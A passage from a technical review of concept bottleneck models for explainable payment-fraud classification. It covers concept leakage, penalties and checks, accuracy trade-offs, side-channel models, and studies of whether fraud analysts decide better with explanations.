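Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. I think this confuses explaining the model's decisions with explaining the right answers. A bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts and independent training accounts for its own decisions, including the wrong ones. The incomplete list can't account for the right answers, but that is a problem of accuracy.

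### Penalties on surplus information

A developer can also add a penalty to the training loss, such as one on correlation between concepts, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that uncorrelated representations still leaked. Two quantities can have zero correlation even when one determines the other. For example, x determines x², but the two are uncorrelated if x is distributed symmetrically around zero.

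Almudévar and colleagues penalise the surplus itself. Each concept's raw score has a target of +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from the target. During training, they also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the raw score.

The noise is essential. In the worked case, the probabilities 0.61 and 0.59 correspond to raw scores of 0.45 and 0.36. With this much noise, a decision layer using that difference could get only about 52% of decisions right. To get 98% right, the network would have to move the two kinds of payment four units apart, which would raise the penalty from 0.0002 to 2 nats per payment, before weighting.

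The table gives the results in percent. "Leak" is the share of uncertainty about the omitted attributes that the scores remove. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small photographs.

| Model | Simple objects: leak | Simple objects: accuracy | CIFAR-10: leak | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Birds: leak | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Weak penalty | 10.7 | 92.7 | 18.0 | 72.4 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
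| Strong penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

On simple objects, the weak penalty removed over 60% of the leak and lowered accuracy by seven points. The strong penalty removed all of the leak, but left the model almost unable to do the task. The method hardly worked on CIFAR-10, where even the strong penalty left 17.6 of the original 18.5 points of leak. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that the leak is hard to remove when images vary a lot. Payments also vary a lot, so a fraud team shouldn't assume the penalty has worked without measuring how much leak remains.

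Concept accuracy hardly changed, and on CIFAR-10 and the bird data the weaker penalties made corrections more effective than the alternatives did. A weak penalty is therefore worth trying for a team that wants to keep graded scores.

### Checks before analysts see the explanations

A developer can test for most of these failures with a few hundred expert-labelled payments.

| Check | Warning sign | What it can miss |
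|---|---|---|
| Train several decision layers, from simple to flexible, on the expert labels | The model makes better decisions than any of them | Leakage that only makes up for badly predicted concepts |
| Replace every predicted concept with its expert label | Decisions get worse | Leakage in models trained to expect such corrections |
| Predict fraud from a concept's score among payments with the same label for that concept | The score separates fraudulent from honest payments | Whether the cause is leakage or a real difference in degree |
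| Change a field that the concept shouldn't depend on | The concept's score changes the decision | Fields that the developer didn't think to change |
| Measure concept accuracy for each combination of concepts | The model gets one combination consistently wrong | Combinations without expert labels |
| Retrain with the concept labels shuffled between payments | Decisions stay almost as good | Whether the original model leaks, since this shows only that the design can |

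Predicting fraud from the score is a much more sensitive test than checking calibration. In the worked case, the calibration check needed thousands of labels, but a few dozen payments would show that every fraud scores higher than every honest payment. Debole and colleagues extend this test to whole lists of concepts. They start with the concepts whose true labels are least related to the decision and check whether the predicted scores predict the decision better than those labels do.

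A statistical test of which concepts matter would not catch the leak. Xu and colleagues compare each concept's score with a synthetic copy that has similar correlations but no information about the decision, and keep the concepts that clearly beat their copies. In the worked case, "suspicious email" would pass easily, because the test examines only the score, not the concept the score is named after. With standard training, the test marked over 80% of concepts as important. Xu and colleagues attribute this to every learned concept depending partly on the decision.

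Changing one piece of evidence is easier in a payment record than in a photograph, because each piece has its own field. The check also needs no expert labels, so it is sensible to run it first. The developer can swap the delivery countries of two payments, leave everything else alone, and see whether the score for "suspicious email" changes. She should multiply any change by the concept's decision weight, because even a small one can alter the decision. With a weight of 500, a change from 0.59 to 0.61 moves the raw decision score by 10, enough to turn an approval into a rejection.

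## Does the explanation loss make the classifier less accurate?

The explanation loss can make the classifier less accurate, but the published results are mixed. Sarkar and colleagues' classifier became more accurate on animal photographs when they added concept labels, while some of Belém and colleagues' models predicted concepts relatively well but caught very little fraud.

Accuracy can fall for three reasons. The concept list may leave out information needed for the decision. The two losses may push a score in opposite directions, as they did for the good customer history of a stolen account. The concept labels may also be wrong, so that the network learns something less useful than the real concepts. A fraud team needs to know which problem it has, because the remedy could be a longer concept list, a different loss weight or better labels.

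### The limit set by missing concepts

Suppose "suspicious email" is the only concept present in 20% of the payments in a review queue. Of these payments, 30% are fraudulent and 70% are honest. All the fraudulent payments go to one country and none of the honest ones do, so a classifier with access to the raw data could separate them perfectly.

A decision based only on the concepts has to treat all these payments alike. If it approves them, it is wrong about the frauds, which are 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of all payments. If it rejects them, it is wrong about 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. Choosing at random doesn't help either. If the classifier rejects each of these payments with probability t, its error is

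0.2 × [0.3(1 − t) + 0.7t] = 0.06 + 0.08t

which is lowest when t = 0. The classifier therefore errs on at least 6% of all payments, even if it is right about the other 80%. Adding up over every pattern c gives the general limit:

error ≥ Σ P(c) · (1 − share of the largest class in pattern c)

Adding a concept that splits the pattern, such as "unusual destination", can lower this limit, but more training data, a larger network or a different α can't.

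The limit applies to yes-or-no concepts. A bottleneck that passes graded scores to the decision layer can exceed it, because two payments with the same concepts may have different scores. Some of that difference may reflect how strongly a concept applies, and the rest is leakage.

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) tests a severe version of this problem. Its models sort photographs of celebrities into 256 classes using only six yes-or-no concepts. Six such concepts have 2⁶ = 64 patterns, so a classifier that relied on their true values could output at most 64 classes and would misclassify every photograph from the other 192.

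Fraud is usually too rare for the error rate to be informative, but recall has a similar limit. Suppose 200 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and 90 of those frauds show no suspicious concept, nor do 9,000 of the 9,800 honest payments. A 5% false positive rate allows 490 false alarms. Even if the classifier caught the other 110 frauds without any false alarms, then flagged random payments with no suspicious concept until it reached 490 false alarms, it would catch only about five more frauds, so its recall can't exceed about 57%.

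### What bad labels cost

Bad labels can reduce accuracy even when the concept list is complete. Suppose half the payments in a dataset are fraudulent, and the only concept is "suspicious items", which is truly present in 80% of the fraudulent payments and 10% of the legitimate ones. Rejecting every payment with the concept gives an error rate of (20% + 10%) / 2 = 15%.

Suppose the concept labels come from a rule that marks 60% of the frauds and 30% of the honest payments. A network that predicts these labels perfectly has a concept loss of zero, but rejecting the marked payments would miss 40% of the frauds and block 30% of the honest payments, an average error of 35%. Giving the concept loss more weight would only make the network match the rule more closely.

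Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) report in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* that even moderate errors in concept labels make decisions less accurate, explanations less interpretable and interventions less effective. Most of the damage to performance came from a small group of vulnerable concepts, whose accuracy fell far more than the average. They reduced the damage with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters that can change slightly without raising the loss much. They also found that the model's uncertainty reliably identifies the vulnerable concepts, so a fraud team with a small labelling budget could start by checking the labels of the concepts its network predicts with the least certainty.

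A developer can test for each cause separately.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing concepts | Train a flexible model to predict fraud from the expert concept labels alone | It catches much less fraud than a classifier with all the features |
| Conflicting gradients | In a parallel design, give the concepts their own hidden layers | The decisions become more accurate |
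| Bad labels | Replace the weak labels with expert labels for the same payments | The decisions become more accurate |

### How much fraud a self-explaining network missed

Bento and colleagues compared three kinds of classifier on an online retailer's payments. They tuned each kind for 50 rounds and reported the best model's recall at a 5% false positive rate.

| Classifier | Fraud recall | Change from the row above |
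|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 68.31% | – |
| Plain neural network | 65.55% | −2.76 points |
| Self-explaining network with a concept bottleneck | 60.59% | −4.96 points |

The self-explaining network caught 7.72 percentage points less of the fraud than the boosted trees did. The plain network, which doesn't give explanations, caught 2.76 points less than the trees, so about a third of the gap comes from using a neural network on data that suits trees better. The other 4.96 points come from making the network explain its decisions. The test set had about one million payments, 2% of them fraudulent, so the self-explaining network missed roughly 1,000 more frauds than the plain network.

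The test set has about 20,000 frauds, so the choice of test payments should change each recall by well under one point. But Bento and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs of the same model, so the exact split is uncertain.

The 4.96 points also combine all three causes: the self-explaining network has to decide through the concepts, shares its layers between two losses, and learns from imperfect labels. Bento and colleagues didn't train the same network without the concept loss, which would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the narrow concept layer.

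Missing information is probably part of the reason. Bento and colleagues report how often six expert-labelled concepts occurred in fraudulent and honest payments. "Suspicious email", for example, appeared in 30.16% of the frauds but in 18.93% of the honest payments. If the six concepts occurred independently within each class, a rule based only on the experts' labels could catch roughly a fifth of the frauds at a 5% false positive rate.

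This estimate isn't directly comparable with the 60.59%, because real concepts tend to occur together, and because the experts labelled only payments that the retailer's old system was uncertain about, whereas the recall figures cover all payments. The self-explaining network may also have had a longer concept list. Still, the difference is large enough to suspect that the network's concept scores contained more information about fraud than the experts' labels did.

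With ConceptDistil, the merchant keeps the 68.31%, because the boosted trees stay unchanged.

### A trade-off in skin lesion images

*Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (Kadir, Nunnari and Sonntag, 2023) applies an explanation loss to image regions instead of concepts. The network classifies photographs of skin lesions as melanomas, moles or benign keratoses. Its explanations come from Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that contributed most to a prediction. The explanation loss is meant to increase the overlap between the highlighted region and the region a dermatologist would mark. Kadir and colleagues measure overlap as the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one.

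Kadir and colleagues simulated dermatologists' feedback with existing outlines of five visible attributes, such as streaks and globules, which they merged into one region. They trained the network with each loss alone, then with a weighted sum of 70% classification loss and 30% explanation loss.

| Loss | Accuracy | Melanomas detected | Moles detected | Keratoses detected | Average sensitivity | Overlap |
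|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.106 |
| Explanation only | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Combined | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.127 |

Whether the explanation loss makes the classifier less accurate depends on the measure used. Kadir and colleagues conclude that the combined loss improves explanations while preserving classification accuracy. Average sensitivity, which weights the three classes equally, did stay at 0.70, but overall accuracy fell by ten points, mainly because the network recognised far fewer moles. It also detected slightly more melanomas, which a clinic might consider a good trade. Training with the explanation loss alone gave the highest accuracy, but the network missed half the melanomas.

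The samples are also small. The published accuracies are consistent with a test set of about 195 moles, 44 melanomas and 17 keratoses, so misclassifying one more keratosis would lower that class's sensitivity by about six percentage points. The gain in overlap, from 0.106 to 0.127, is much smaller than the spread between images (standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.10). A gain of this size could still be detected by averaging over 250 images, but Kadir and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it may reflect chance variation between runs.

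Their second experiment suggests that accuracy varies a lot between runs. This time, they supplied the feedback in 20 batches of 238 images. After the last batch, the classifier trained with the combined loss had an accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the one trained on classification alone. The combined loss now appeared to help, although with the same weights it had appeared to lower accuracy by ten points before.

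An overlap of 0.127 is also low, since the two regions share only about an eighth of their combined area. Even a perfect region would show the dermatologist only where the network looked, not which concept it had found there, such as streaks or globules.

### When an explanation loss saves data

An explanation loss can also make a classifier more accurate by ruling out models that fit the training data for the wrong reasons. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical account of when this happens.

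They define an explanation g(h, x) as any list of numbers computed from a classifier h and a case x. It could be a list of slopes that show how the output changes with each feature. For each case, an expert specifies a set C(x) of acceptable explanations. The classifier satisfies the constraint if

g(h, x) is in C(x) for every case x

A fraud analyst might require that the fraud score never fall when the number of cards tried in the past week rises. The explanation loss is zero when the explanation meets the analyst's requirement, and otherwise measures how badly the explanation violates it.

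Let H(τ) be the set of classifiers whose average explanation loss over all cases is at most τ. The developer has n cases with decision labels and k cases with constraints. Among the classifiers whose explanation loss on the k cases averages at most τ, she picks the one with the lowest error on the n labelled cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new cases is at most

best error in H(τ − ε) + 2 · Rₙ(H(τ + ε)) + 2 · √( ln(4/δ) / 2n )

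Here Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the classifiers in a set can fit random labels on n cases. A large set can fit almost any labels, so a good fit to the training data is weak evidence that a classifier from that set will do well on new cases. The margin ε accounts for the constraint being checked on only k cases.

A constraint lowers the second term by leaving fewer classifiers to choose from, but it can raise the first by excluding the best one. For a reasonable set of classifiers, the second term shrinks as the number of labelled cases grows, while the first doesn't. So an explanation loss is most likely to help when decision labels are scarce. A payments company with millions of labelled payments has little to gain from a smaller set of classifiers, and would still lose accuracy if the constraint excluded the best one.

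The result requires both samples to be random samples of the population on which the classifier will be used. It must also be possible to learn from a sample whether a classifier satisfies the constraint on new cases, which isn't true of every constraint. And at least one classifier that satisfies the constraint must be accurate. The constraint doesn't have to be perfectly correct, because Pukdee and colleagues allow the best classifier to violate it.

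They calculate the saving for linear models when the expert knows the direction of the correct slopes to within an angle τ. If the cases are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the usual limit on the complexity shrinks by a factor of

p · sin(τ) + (1 − p)/2, where p = erf( √d · sin(τ) / √2 )

and erf is the standard error function. For 100 features and an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), p is 0.68 and the factor is 0.23. Because the limit falls with the square root of n, the constraint reduces it as much as having 19 times as many labelled cases would. For networks with one hidden layer, a similar constraint improves on the usual limit only if it is tight enough, and the requirement becomes stricter as the number of hidden units grows.

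Pukdee and colleagues also tested imperfect constraints on two text datasets, YouTube and Yelp. They took the constraints from simple rules, such as treating the word "delicious" in a restaurant review as a sign of a positive opinion. Averaged over 40 runs, their method was more accurate than the alternatives for most numbers of labelled texts.

One of those alternatives, the usual weighted sum of two losses, did worse than the paper's method, which alternates between two steps. The method first trains a teacher model that satisfies the constraints while staying close to the current classifier, then trains the classifier on the labels and the teacher's predictions. The teacher's predictions also let the method learn from unlabelled texts, which the weighted sum doesn't use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the losses are combined.

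These calculations cover only constraints on slopes. Concepts can also narrow the choice of models, at least in a bottleneck. Three yes-or-no concepts form eight patterns, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible decision rules, no matter how many features a payment has. If the true concepts are known, 1,000 labelled payments are enough to measure the error of all 256 rules to within about 7 percentage points, with 95% confidence. With 14 concepts, there are 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ rules and this guarantee no longer holds, unless the developer restricts the decision layer to a simpler form, such as a weighted sum. In a parallel design, a concept loss may not narrow the choice at all, because the decision has its own output.

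### Recovering accuracy through extra channels

When a developer can't complete the concept list, the simplest way to let more information reach the decision is to add unlabelled units to the bottleneck. But Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that this makes the model harder to interpret and less responsive to interventions.

Their alternative, the concept embedding model, attaches the extra information to the concepts. The network computes two lists of numbers for each concept, c⁺ for when the concept is present and c⁻ for when it is absent. It also predicts the probability p that the concept is present, and passes this mixture to the decision layer:

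c = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

Suppose "suspicious email" has a probability of 0.8 for a payment, with c⁺ = (1.0, 0.3) and c⁻ = (−0.5, 0.2). The decision layer receives (0.70, 0.28). If an analyst confirms that the email is suspicious, the probability becomes 1 and the decision layer receives (1.0, 0.3). During training, the program makes some of these corrections at random so the decision layer learns to respond to them.

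The 6% limit no longer applies, because the network computes both lists from the payment's features. Two payments with a suspicious email can have different values of c⁺, so the decision layer can tell them apart. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that their models were at least as accurate as ordinary networks without concepts. They also report that correcting the concepts improved their models more than it improved standard bottlenecks.

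The analyst sees only the probability of 0.8, though, and the lists can leak information other than the concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' measure of concept quality doesn't rule this out. It groups cases with similar lists and checks whether the cases in each group have the same concept label, which tests whether the lists contain the concept but not whether they contain anything else. The accuracy of these models is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can explain its decisions without becoming less accurate.

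*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how much a classifier depends on such extra information. It treats concept embedding models and bottlenecks with extra units as versions of one design, in which information can reach the decision through a side channel without going through the concepts. The channel is switched off by replacing its value with one that doesn't depend on the case, for example by averaging over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of cases in which the decision stays the same when the channel is off.

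In the earlier example, the classifier rejected a payment only because the delivery country added 2.5 to a concept score of −1.5. If the channel adds 0.2 on average, switching it off replaces the 2.5 with 0.2. The total is then −1.3 and the classifier approves the payment, so this payment lowers the SIS.

Missing concepts limit the classifier's accuracy, and using the channel to get past that limit lowers the SIS. With the concept list in the worked case, the classifier has an error of at least 6% when the channel is off. Turning the channel on can correct those errors only by changing decisions, so reaching zero error means changing the decisions on at least 6% of payments, which leaves an SIS of no more than 94%.

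Debot and Marra also add an agreement loss, weighted by β, that penalizes differences between the classifier's predictions with and without the side channel. A high β makes the classifier behave like an ordinary bottleneck, while β = 0 lets it use the side channel freely. They found that leading models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, and that the penalty made the models substantially more interpretable and more responsive to interventions.

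A decision layer that is too simple can make a model use its side channel even when the concepts are sufficient, and can also encourage leakage. For example, a weighted sum can't express the rule about foreign cards and foreign buyers, so the model has to rely on the side channel to capture it. A developer who sees a low SIS should therefore try a more flexible decision layer before adding concepts.

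A team that reports an SIS should include its margin of error. Debot and Marra give 58% to 62% as the 95% interval for a score of 60% measured on 1,000 cases, but the inequality they use gives roughly 56% to 64%.

### Is the trade-off an artefact?

Li (2026) argues in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* that accuracy and explanation trade off only because developers treat them as separate objectives, and that each should improve the other if they are coupled properly.

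Li tests this with a system built on a language model. The model reads labelled records and writes rules about, for example, which customers leave a bank. It then uses the rules to predict each new case from its record. In a reflection step, it sees some of its mistakes and rewrites the rules. The system repeats this cycle from different starting prompts and keeps the rules that most of the resulting explanations share.

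| Version | Bank customers: accuracy | Transplant survival: error in months |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts without explaining | 0.903 | 21.3 |
| Explains and predicts, without reflection | 0.838 | 26.4 |
| All three steps, but only once | 0.736 | 38.4 |
| Full system | 0.921 | 19.8 |

The full system was the most accurate, but writing explanations didn't help by itself. Without reflection, the version that explained was 6.5 points less accurate on bank customers than the version that only predicted. The gain appeared with reflection, when the system repeatedly corrected its rules against known answers. The version without explanations never got these corrections, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the explanations or the extra training caused the gain.

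An experiment on 9.8 million records from a live-streaming platform comes closer to a fair test. Li gave one version of the system the same repeated training but replaced its explanations with irrelevant text of similar length. This version predicted clicks with an accuracy of 0.711, compared with 0.771 for the full system and 0.761 for the best specialised model. The content of the explanations clearly mattered, but Li's prompt instructed the model to base its prediction strictly on the text it received, so the irrelevant text may have lowered accuracy. Testing a version with repeated training and no text would settle whether the explanations helped or the irrelevant text did harm.

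Li also proves that a faithful explanation limits the loss of accuracy. "Faithful" here means close to the true relationships in the data, not to the classifier's own reasoning, so it makes sense that such explanations help with prediction. The theorem compares a model guided by an explanation with the best model available, so it shows how the guided model could match the accuracy of the best unexplained model, but not how it could exceed it.

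The system uses no concept labels or explanation loss, and its predictions can draw on the whole record, so missing concepts can't limit it the way they limit a bottleneck. Li also expects a specialised model to have an advantage when the evidence is spread over hundreds of weak features, because short written rules can't describe it all. This is another case of missing concepts, and it may well apply to payment data. Li's results are better evidence that explanations can help a weak predictor than that the trade-off is an artefact. Li finds that reflection adds little once the predictor is strong, which fits Pukdee and colleagues' argument that constraints help most when labels are scarce.

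Other recent comparisons are also mixed. ECO-Concept was about as accurate as an ordinary text classifier, and in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, adding the concept loss improved decisions. But when Almudévar and colleagues strongly penalized information beyond the named concepts, accuracy collapsed on pictures of simple objects. The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on how much of that extra information the classifier can still use in its decision.

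### How to report a trade-off

The developer should train models with several values of α, because comparing the accuracy of one model with explanations and one without can't show whether another setting would have been better. She should measure the accuracy of both the decisions and the concepts on expert-labelled cases. She should also test the same network without a concept loss (α = 1), a plain network, and the best classifier of any kind. The figures in this example are invented, and each is the average of five training runs.

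| Model | Fraud recall at 5% false positives | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 68.2% | – |
| Plain network | 65.4% | – |
| Bottleneck, α = 1 | 63.9% | 52% |
| Bottleneck, α = 0.9 | 63.7% | 70% |
| Bottleneck, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 77% |
| Bottleneck, α = 0.1 | 57.5% | 78% |

Recall here is 2.8 points lower with a network than with boosted trees, and the narrow concept layer lowers it by another 1.5. Adding the concept loss at α = 0.5 lowers it by 1.1 more. Reducing α from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers recall by a further 5.3 points and raises concept AUC by only one point, which is a poor trade. A developer who compared only the boosted trees with the bottleneck at α = 0.1 would report a 10.7-point drop in recall and might give up on explanations altogether.

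The team can plot recall against concept AUC, with one point for each α and error bars for the spread between runs. Horizontal lines mark the recall of the plain network and the boosted trees. The graph shows how much recall is lost for each improvement in the concepts, so the team can choose an α based on what a missed fraud costs and how much its analysts use the explanations.

Repeated runs matter because networks trained from different random starting points can differ by as much as the effect being measured. If recall has a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs, the averages for two settings with five runs each must differ by about 1.2 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The apparent drop of 1.1 points at α = 0.5 is therefore not established. With 40 runs per setting, as in Pukdee and colleagues' text experiments, a difference of 0.4 points would be enough.

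Every model should get the same training data and the same number of tuning rounds, and the developer should choose α on separate validation data. For models with a side channel, she should vary β in the same way and plot recall against the SIS. She should also plot a second curve with expert labels in place of the predicted concepts, because leakage can make explanations seem to reduce accuracy less than they do.

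## Can analysts check these explanations, and do they decide better with them?

Training a classifier to explain its decisions takes work and may lower its recall, so a fraud team needs a benefit that justifies it. The most likely benefit is that analysts can catch some of the classifier's mistakes by comparing the concepts with the case file. That helps only if analysts can check the concepts quickly and make better decisions as a result.

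### What makes an explanation checkable

An analyst can check an explanation directly only if it meets three requirements. She must be able to confirm or refute each concept from the case record, without knowing anything about the model. The list of concepts must be short enough to read in the time she has. And she must be able to see how the concepts lead to the decision, so that she knows what it means for the decision when one of them is false.

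Three of the concepts that Balayan and colleagues drew up for JOEL meet the first requirement to very different degrees.

| Concept | What confirms it | What refutes it | What she has to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed address | One impossible or incomplete line | A normal address | One field |
| Suspicious customer | Any fact about the customer that she finds suspicious | No single fact | The customer's whole history |
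| Nothing suspicious | No single fact | Any fact that she finds suspicious | The whole file |

An analyst can check a concept like "malformed address" in seconds, and two analysts who have agreed on what counts as malformed will nearly always give the same answer. "Suspicious customer" is harder to check because it doesn't specify which fact to look for. If the analyst finds nothing odd, the model may be wrong, or she may have missed what it detected.

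"Nothing suspicious" is even harder to check, because confirming it takes as long as reviewing the payment with no explanation. An analyst may also refute it by mistake. If the file contains 20 harmless details and she wrongly finds each one odd 2% of the time, she will refute "nothing suspicious" on about a third of the payments for which it is true (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%).

JOEL's scores for both these concepts ranked payments worse than chance against the experts' labels, so the concepts that most need checking are also slow to check. A developer could help by showing the evidence with the concept, such as "suspicious customer: six cards tried in the past week".

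A bottleneck with a single decision layer makes it easy to show how the concepts lead to the decision. For the payment in the worked example, the screen could list +1.6 for "suspicious email", +0.6 for "suspicious payment", −0.6 for "good customer history" and a constant of −1, for a total of 0.6. An analyst who finds that the email address is ordinary can see that removing the 1.6 leaves −1, which means an approval. In a parallel design, which has no such sum, she can refute the concept and still not know what to do about the score.

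### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how people handle longer lists of concepts. They recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and showed each person ten photographs of places such as bedrooms. Three groups, with lists of 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively, marked which concepts were present in each photograph. The software used these marks to calculate a score for each of four classes, and participants then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw example photographs of each class instead of concepts.

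| Explanation | Concepts recognised, of those present | Median time per photograph | Model's class identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column is the share of photographs for which the participant's own marks gave the highest score to the class the model predicted. Concepts were hardly better than example photographs, which took less time.

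With longer lists, people spent less time on each concept (about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts, compared with 2.2 seconds with 8) and missed more of them. In a later experiment, fraud analysts spent an average of 51 seconds on each payment when they had the model's score, so a list of 32 concepts could take up nearly all of that time.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend no more than 32 concepts, mainly because of what participants preferred. 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The recognition results support a lower limit, since performance dropped by more than ten percentage points between 8 and 16 concepts. Fraud analysts know their concepts better than crowdworkers do, but a concept like "suspicious email" is harder to judge than whether a photograph contains a lamp.

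A developer can show a long list of concepts in stages. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) groups similar visual concepts into clusters, so that a user can start with an overview and open only the clusters that interest her. With JOEL's hierarchy, the screen could similarly show "suspicious billing shipping" first and reveal "malformed address" when the analyst selects it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder for a model to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. They trained simple classifiers on the features of an existing image network and compared average precision, adjusted as if every concept and class were equally rare. For scene photographs, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The five concepts that contributed most to one explanation of "bathroom",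 including "toilet" and "shower", were all harder to learn than "bathroom".

The adjustment makes the comparison fair, but it also makes concepts look less reliable than they would be in use. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the images that contain a concept and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If one image in ten contains the concept, 67% of the detections are correct. If only one in 200 does, the rate assumed for birds, 8% are correct. Still, a network that recognises bathrooms more easily than bathtubs probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by first finding the bathtub. For the same reason, a fraud team should doubt explanations that use a concept its network predicts much less well than fraud.

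### Feature scores in front of fraud analysts

Jesus et al. and Amarasinghe et al. tested explanations with professional fraud analysts, but these explanations were feature scores. Both teams used the same merchant, the same three analysts and the same explanation tools (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter). Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the fraud score and green if they lowered it.

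Jesus and colleagues took payments that the model was uncertain about and resampled them so that half were fraudulent. The analysts reviewed 200 payments with only the data, 200 with the data and the model's score, and 300 with explanations from each tool.

| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments rejected | Average time | Accuracy if 15% were fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
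| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s | 77.0% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s | 72.1% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s | 80.5% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s | 78.1% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s | 79.5% |

The last column reweights each condition's results to reflect that only about 15% of the payments this merchant's analysts review are fraudulent. With half the payments fraudulent, the analysts were most accurate with the data alone, but with 15% they would have been more accurate with any of the three explanations. This assumes that they would have behaved the same way with fewer frauds, which may not be true. Even so, it suggests that the apparent harm from explanations depended on how the researchers drew the sample.

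Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the actual fraud rate and 500 payments in each condition. They let the analysts escalate payments to a senior colleague, as they would at work, and added two placebo conditions. One showed randomly chosen features as the explanation, and the other showed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue. Writing v for the value of a payment, they calculate

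regret = (3 · v for each missed fraud + 0.8 · v for each blocked honest payment) / (4 · v for each honest payment)

with each part added up over all the payments. The 4 stands for the sale itself plus an estimated three times its value in future purchases. At this fraud rate, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the real analysts managed in any condition. Her regret would be about 13%, however, if fraudulent and honest payments had the same average value, and that is worse than any of the results below.

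| Information shown | Regret | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | "Sure" of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 12% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 24% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 33% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 36% |
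| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | – |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | – |

The model's score made the analysts faster, partly because they escalated fewer payments. The explanations slowed them down again and didn't significantly change regret or accuracy. Random features did about as well as real explanations. Yet the analysts felt surer of their decisions with real explanations, and surest with LIME, which had the highest regret. Asking analysts only whether they liked the explanations would therefore give a misleadingly positive result.

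This is good evidence against a large benefit from feature scores, but it can't rule out a modest one. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the share of frauds caught has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. Reliably detecting a ten-point improvement would take about 2,600 payments per condition. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with the placebos last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations by then.

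In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for explanations they could easily verify against other parts of the data. They also wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been on earlier payments, and one asked for everything important to be in a single window. Named concepts could be easier to verify against other data than feature scores are, but neither experiment tested that.

### The verification argument

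*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps a person verify the model's answer, which would explain why so many explanations fail to help. Suppose a model classifies a maze as solvable and draws a path through it as the explanation. A person can check the path in seconds, while finding one herself could take minutes. If the path runs through a wall, she knows she has to solve the maze herself.

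Fok and Weld aim for complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either alone. If the person can verify the model's answers perfectly, even a poor model makes this possible. Suppose the model is right 10% of the time and the person 80% of the time. She can accept the model's correct answers and solve the rest herself, so together they are right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of cases.

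To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tests from earlier studies, including the fraud experiment by Jesus and colleagues:

- In five tests, the explanation made the answer verifiable, and people and model together did better than either alone in all five.
- In the other 24, it didn't. People and model together did better in only three of these tests, and in those three they also did so without the explanation.

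The pattern fits the argument perfectly, but we should treat it with some caution because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The five successes also involved different kinds of task from the other tests, mostly answering questions from a text, so something else about those tasks may have made the explanations useful. None of the 29 tests used named concepts.

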